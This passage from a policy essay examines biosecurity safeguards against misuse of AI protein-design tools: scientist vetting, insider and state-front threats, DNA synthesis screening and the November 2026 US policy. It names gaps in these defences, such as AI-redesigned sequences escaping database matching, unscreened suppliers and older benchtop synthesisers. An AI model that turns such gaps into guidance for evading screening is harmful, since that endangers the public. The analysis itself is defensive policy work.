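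Technical measures can partly protect privacy. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps business customers' data on cloud storage they control and, by default, leaves any human review to them. This would suit a drug company with valuable secrets. But if Anthropic used it for vetted biologists, an institution that intended harm would be reviewing its own activity. For the most hazardous functions, an independent reviewer bound by confidentiality would be better than either the customer or the developer.

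### What can identity checks not catch?

How much vetting reduces the danger depends on who the dangerous people are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people want to cause mass casualties and would use a certain tool. Ten have scientific credentials and a 1 per cent chance of success each, and the other 990 are untrained and have a 0.01 per cent chance each. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 from the credentialed group and 0.099 from the untrained group. Vetting that stopped all the untrained people but none of the credentialed ones would cut the total by only about half. If the credentialed people had a 0.1 per cent chance each, the same vetting would cut the total by about 91 per cent.

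An insider passes every identity check because their identity is real. The second tier of the know-your-scientist system may not help either, since someone with an approved project on a dangerous virus has a good explanation for every flagged design. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves this problem. They rely on monitoring over time and the fear of losing a career to deter people who know the host can trace their work.

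Developers can make an insider's task harder by approving a project instead of a person. Access would cover only the functions that the project needs and would end when the project does. Developers could also require a second scientist to approve the most sensitive requests, so an insider would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. OpenAI's conditions on reporting misconduct and reviewing access serve a similar purpose, although the company depends on the customer to carry them out. An insider would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and suppliers and colleagues might notice.

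A state-backed institution is harder to deal with because the body that vouches for the user is part of the deception and can supply genuine identity documents, real publications and a biosafety committee. Anthropic's threat assessment described state-linked researchers who evade its access controls. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up front institutions, but point out that banks have found ways to detect criminals behind complicated company structures. Hosts could look for similar signs, such as supposedly separate institutes that share managers or make the same pattern of requests.

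That method works best against a front set up for the purpose, and much less well against an established university that does some secret military work. Refusing every institution in certain countries would catch more of these universities, but it would also exclude many honest scientists and end collaborations that help to monitor outbreaks. A host could instead offer institutions in those countries only the less hazardous functions. If a function would substantially help a state weapons programme, the developer may have to withhold it from everyone outside a few closely supervised sites, because the programme's scientists can have good credentials too.

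## What can checks on DNA orders add?

To make a protein or virus designed by an AI model, a person usually needs made-to-order DNA or RNA, which laboratories often buy from specialised companies. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before the companies ship them. In 2006, US government advisers recommended concentrating on this step. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers still see it as the key point for intercepting misuse.

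Checks on DNA orders appeal to people who disagree about AI because they would be useful even if AI gave attackers no help. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the concern behind these checks to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. DNA then cost more than $10 per nucleotide, or letter. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands.

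Suppose a sceptic expects one serious attempt to buy dangerous DNA in the next 20 years, an alarmed official expects five, and both think screening orders would stop half of them. The sceptic then expects screening to prevent 0.5 attempts, and the official expects it to prevent 2.5. They still disagree about its value, but both will support it if it is cheap enough.

In June 2026 an open letter called for a law requiring screening of DNA orders. FAI, an American think tank, helped to organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Signing was easy for the AI companies, since the burden would fall on companies that make synthetic DNA. It is more impressive that leaders of those companies also signed.

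### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene for a surface protein of a dangerous influenza virus to test a vaccine. The supplier's software compares the order with databases of known sequences. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that suppliers compare both the DNA and the protein it encodes.

Many living things share similar genes, so a resemblance to a pathogen is not enough to make an order suspicious. Screening software usually looks for the best match, the known sequence closest to the one ordered. It flags the order if that match is a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and clears the order if the match is harmless. This rule correctly flags the influenza gene.

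The supplier also checks that the university is legitimate, that the person ordering is who they claim to be, and that the stated purpose makes sense. A reviewer with biological training then considers the sequence and the customer together. The vaccine laboratory would probably get its gene after a short exchange of emails. If the same order came from someone who had no laboratory and would not explain the purpose, the supplier should refuse it and tell the authorities.

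Both checks are necessary, because an insider can pass the customer check and an unlisted hazard can pass the sequence check.

### When a design resembles nothing on the list

Comparing DNA orders with known sequences works only if a dangerous order resembles something in the database. An AI-redesigned protein may do the same job as a natural one with a quite different sequence, which is why the software missed some designs in the Microsoft-led study.

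The software has improved since. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools on short fragments of AI-redesigned proteins. Two of the tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, which is better than the US government's 2024 framework asked for. The other two improved after an upgrade. Wittmann and colleagues still think developers urgently need other methods. The danger from the missed designs is uncertain. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that researchers have validated the function of only some such proteins in the laboratory, so the others may not work.

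The main alternative is to predict what a sequence would do. AI models can help because a working protein has to fold into a stable shape and fit its target, and these requirements produce patterns that the models can learn. Very few possible sequences meet the requirements. A protein is a chain of building blocks of 20 kinds, so a fairly short chain of 75 has 20⁷⁵ possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Beyond sequence similarity* cites an estimate that fewer than one in 100 billion sequences can perform even a simple binding task.

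Screening also requires much less than predicting everything a protein does. The software only has to determine whether it can confidently rule out a particular harmful function. A small model trained on one type of toxin could classify a protein as lacking the function, probably having it, or possibly having it. In either of the last two cases, the order would go to a reviewer. Screening could then expand from toxins to proteins that viruses use to enter cells. Functions that depend heavily on the host, such as suppressing its immune system, are harder and would have to come later.

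Using more models produces more false alarms. Suppose a supplier runs 100 specialised models and each wrongly flags one harmless order in 1,000. If their errors are independent, at least one model will flag about 9.5 per cent of harmless orders (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A supplier with 100,000 orders a year would have to review about 9,500, which at half an hour each would take nearly three full-time employees. *Beyond sequence similarity* suggests combining several predictions into one profile of a sequence, which might reduce the number of alarms. Suppliers will probably use predicted function alongside sequence comparison for years before they can rely on predicted function alone.

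AI developers could help by marking their models' designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without harming their function. A watermark could help a supplier trace a design to a responsible tool and clear it faster. A missing watermark would prove little, since natural proteins and designs from many other tools would not have one.

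### The US policy of November 2026

The US government's 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, screening was to start with orders of at least 200 nucleotides and extend to orders of at least 50 in October 2026. The executive order of May 2025 then directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House to ask whether they had done so.

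The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* set out the main duties.

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life sciences money | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from approved suppliers |
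| Approved suppliers | Send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screening service, check customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years |
| Screening services | Pass the government's tests, report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, test suppliers and screening services by playing the attacker |
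| Department of Health and Human Services | Publish the list of approved suppliers |

Most importantly, suppliers no longer qualify mainly by declaring that they screen orders. A researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier could lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. This is harsh for what might be a careless purchase, so universities would do well to build the list of approved suppliers into their ordering systems.

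The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027. Before then, NIST has to write the standards and test the screening services, but these duties depend on available funding. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but worries about NIST's budget. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the purchasing rule or leave scientists with very few places to buy DNA.

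The policy's main gap is that it applies only to buyers with federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The gap may matter more than this figure suggests, because someone planning an attack does not need a federal grant. The policy would hinder such a person mainly if suppliers chose to check all customers the same way. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will. NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

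### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bipartisan bills could close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. Members of the House introduced the second bill on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, when sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

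Mehta and Hopkins also compare the rules in other countries as they stood around March 2026.

| Place | What the rules would do or already do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Advise suppliers and customers on how to check orders | Published in October 2024, voluntary |
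| New Zealand | Require screening, with details left to regulators | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national rules, though some large suppliers follow an industry standard | No bill reported |

The EU proposal is the broadest because it does not depend on who pays for the research. It leaves audits and enforcement to the member states, so standards could vary within the single market. British guidance is similar in content to the US government's 2023 guidance, but Britain has no funding condition like the American one to make anyone follow it.

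American rules also affect foreign companies. Buyers in the United States account for about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there. This is plausible for large exporters, but less convincing for a small company that serves only its own region and could ignore the American market.

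### Benchtop machines and contract laboratories

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the buyer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Under the new US policy, an approved machine must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. It may work offline only under limited conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but the new policy also controls what they make.

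But the rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. A modest public subsidy for trade-ins would probably be worthwhile, particularly if manufacturers know who bought most of the older machines.

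Contract laboratories, including automated ones that clients direct over the internet, may order DNA on a client's behalf. The supplier may then see a reputable business and never learn who chose the design. The laboratory knows the client and the planned experiment, so it can judge the purpose better than the supplier can. A law that covers the whole market should require such laboratories to verify their clients and pass that information to the supplier with the order. A co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote clients, signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, so at least one person in this business seems open to regulation.

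### How much does screening stop?

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide and find that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Others may screen without announcing it, and the largest companies, which commonly screen, handle far more orders than most of the 700, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Zakaria and colleagues think many suppliers in poorer countries don't screen because their governments have never considered the issue, not because anyone opposes it. If so, free software and training might greatly increase screening there.

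*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals proposed by the funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030, it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught. If the order went to five suppliers whose results were independent, there would be an 81 per cent chance that at least one let it through, but a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one caught it. Screening is therefore much more valuable if suppliers report the orders they refuse and somebody compares the reports quickly. The new US policy requires reporting, but reports rarely cross borders, and Mehta and Hopkins expect mistrust between the United States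 and China to make this worse.

Little public evidence shows how often screening stops a real threat. A refused order may have come from an honest scientist with incomplete paperwork, and a would-be attacker who never places an order leaves no record. Mock orders can test whether the software works, but they cannot show how many real attackers try to order DNA. In the best-known failure, a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequate vetting.

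The US government could soon improve on this. Flagged orders will go to federal authorities, who could publish how many they receive each year, how many they investigate and how many turn out to be harmless. Monrad and colleagues want disclosures to be vague enough that nobody can identify the weakest suppliers, and national totals would meet that condition.

Even perfect screening would not prevent all misuse. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, so she would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

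### Should screening be compulsory?

Screening costs money, and a company that skips it can charge less or ship faster. A voluntary system therefore puts the most careful companies at a disadvantage. This is the strongest economic argument for a law requiring screening, and it explains why manufacturers such as Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed bills that would regulate them. A voluntary system also has the least effect on the companies that most worry security officials.

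Large companies may also support regulation because they can afford compliance more easily than small competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench large companies. A small supplier may receive only a few flagged orders a week, but it still needs someone qualified to judge them. Independent screening services could do much of this work for a fee, so a law should let suppliers use any service that passes the government's tests.

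Companies that sell abroad also fear conflicting requirements. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* raises the possibility that each government will impose its own. An international standard for screening already exists, and national rules could build on it. Customers worry that an order can reveal a valuable unpublished design. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a method meant to protect that information.

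The hardest part of requiring screening is timing. Mehta and Hopkins caution that without validated tests, compulsory screening could become a paperwork exercise, though they think NIST's methods are now good enough for a wider mandate. Congress could pass a law now that requires screening once NIST has approved a minimum number of independent services. Congress should also set a deadline after which suppliers would have to use the best available service, even if NIST had not yet approved enough of them.
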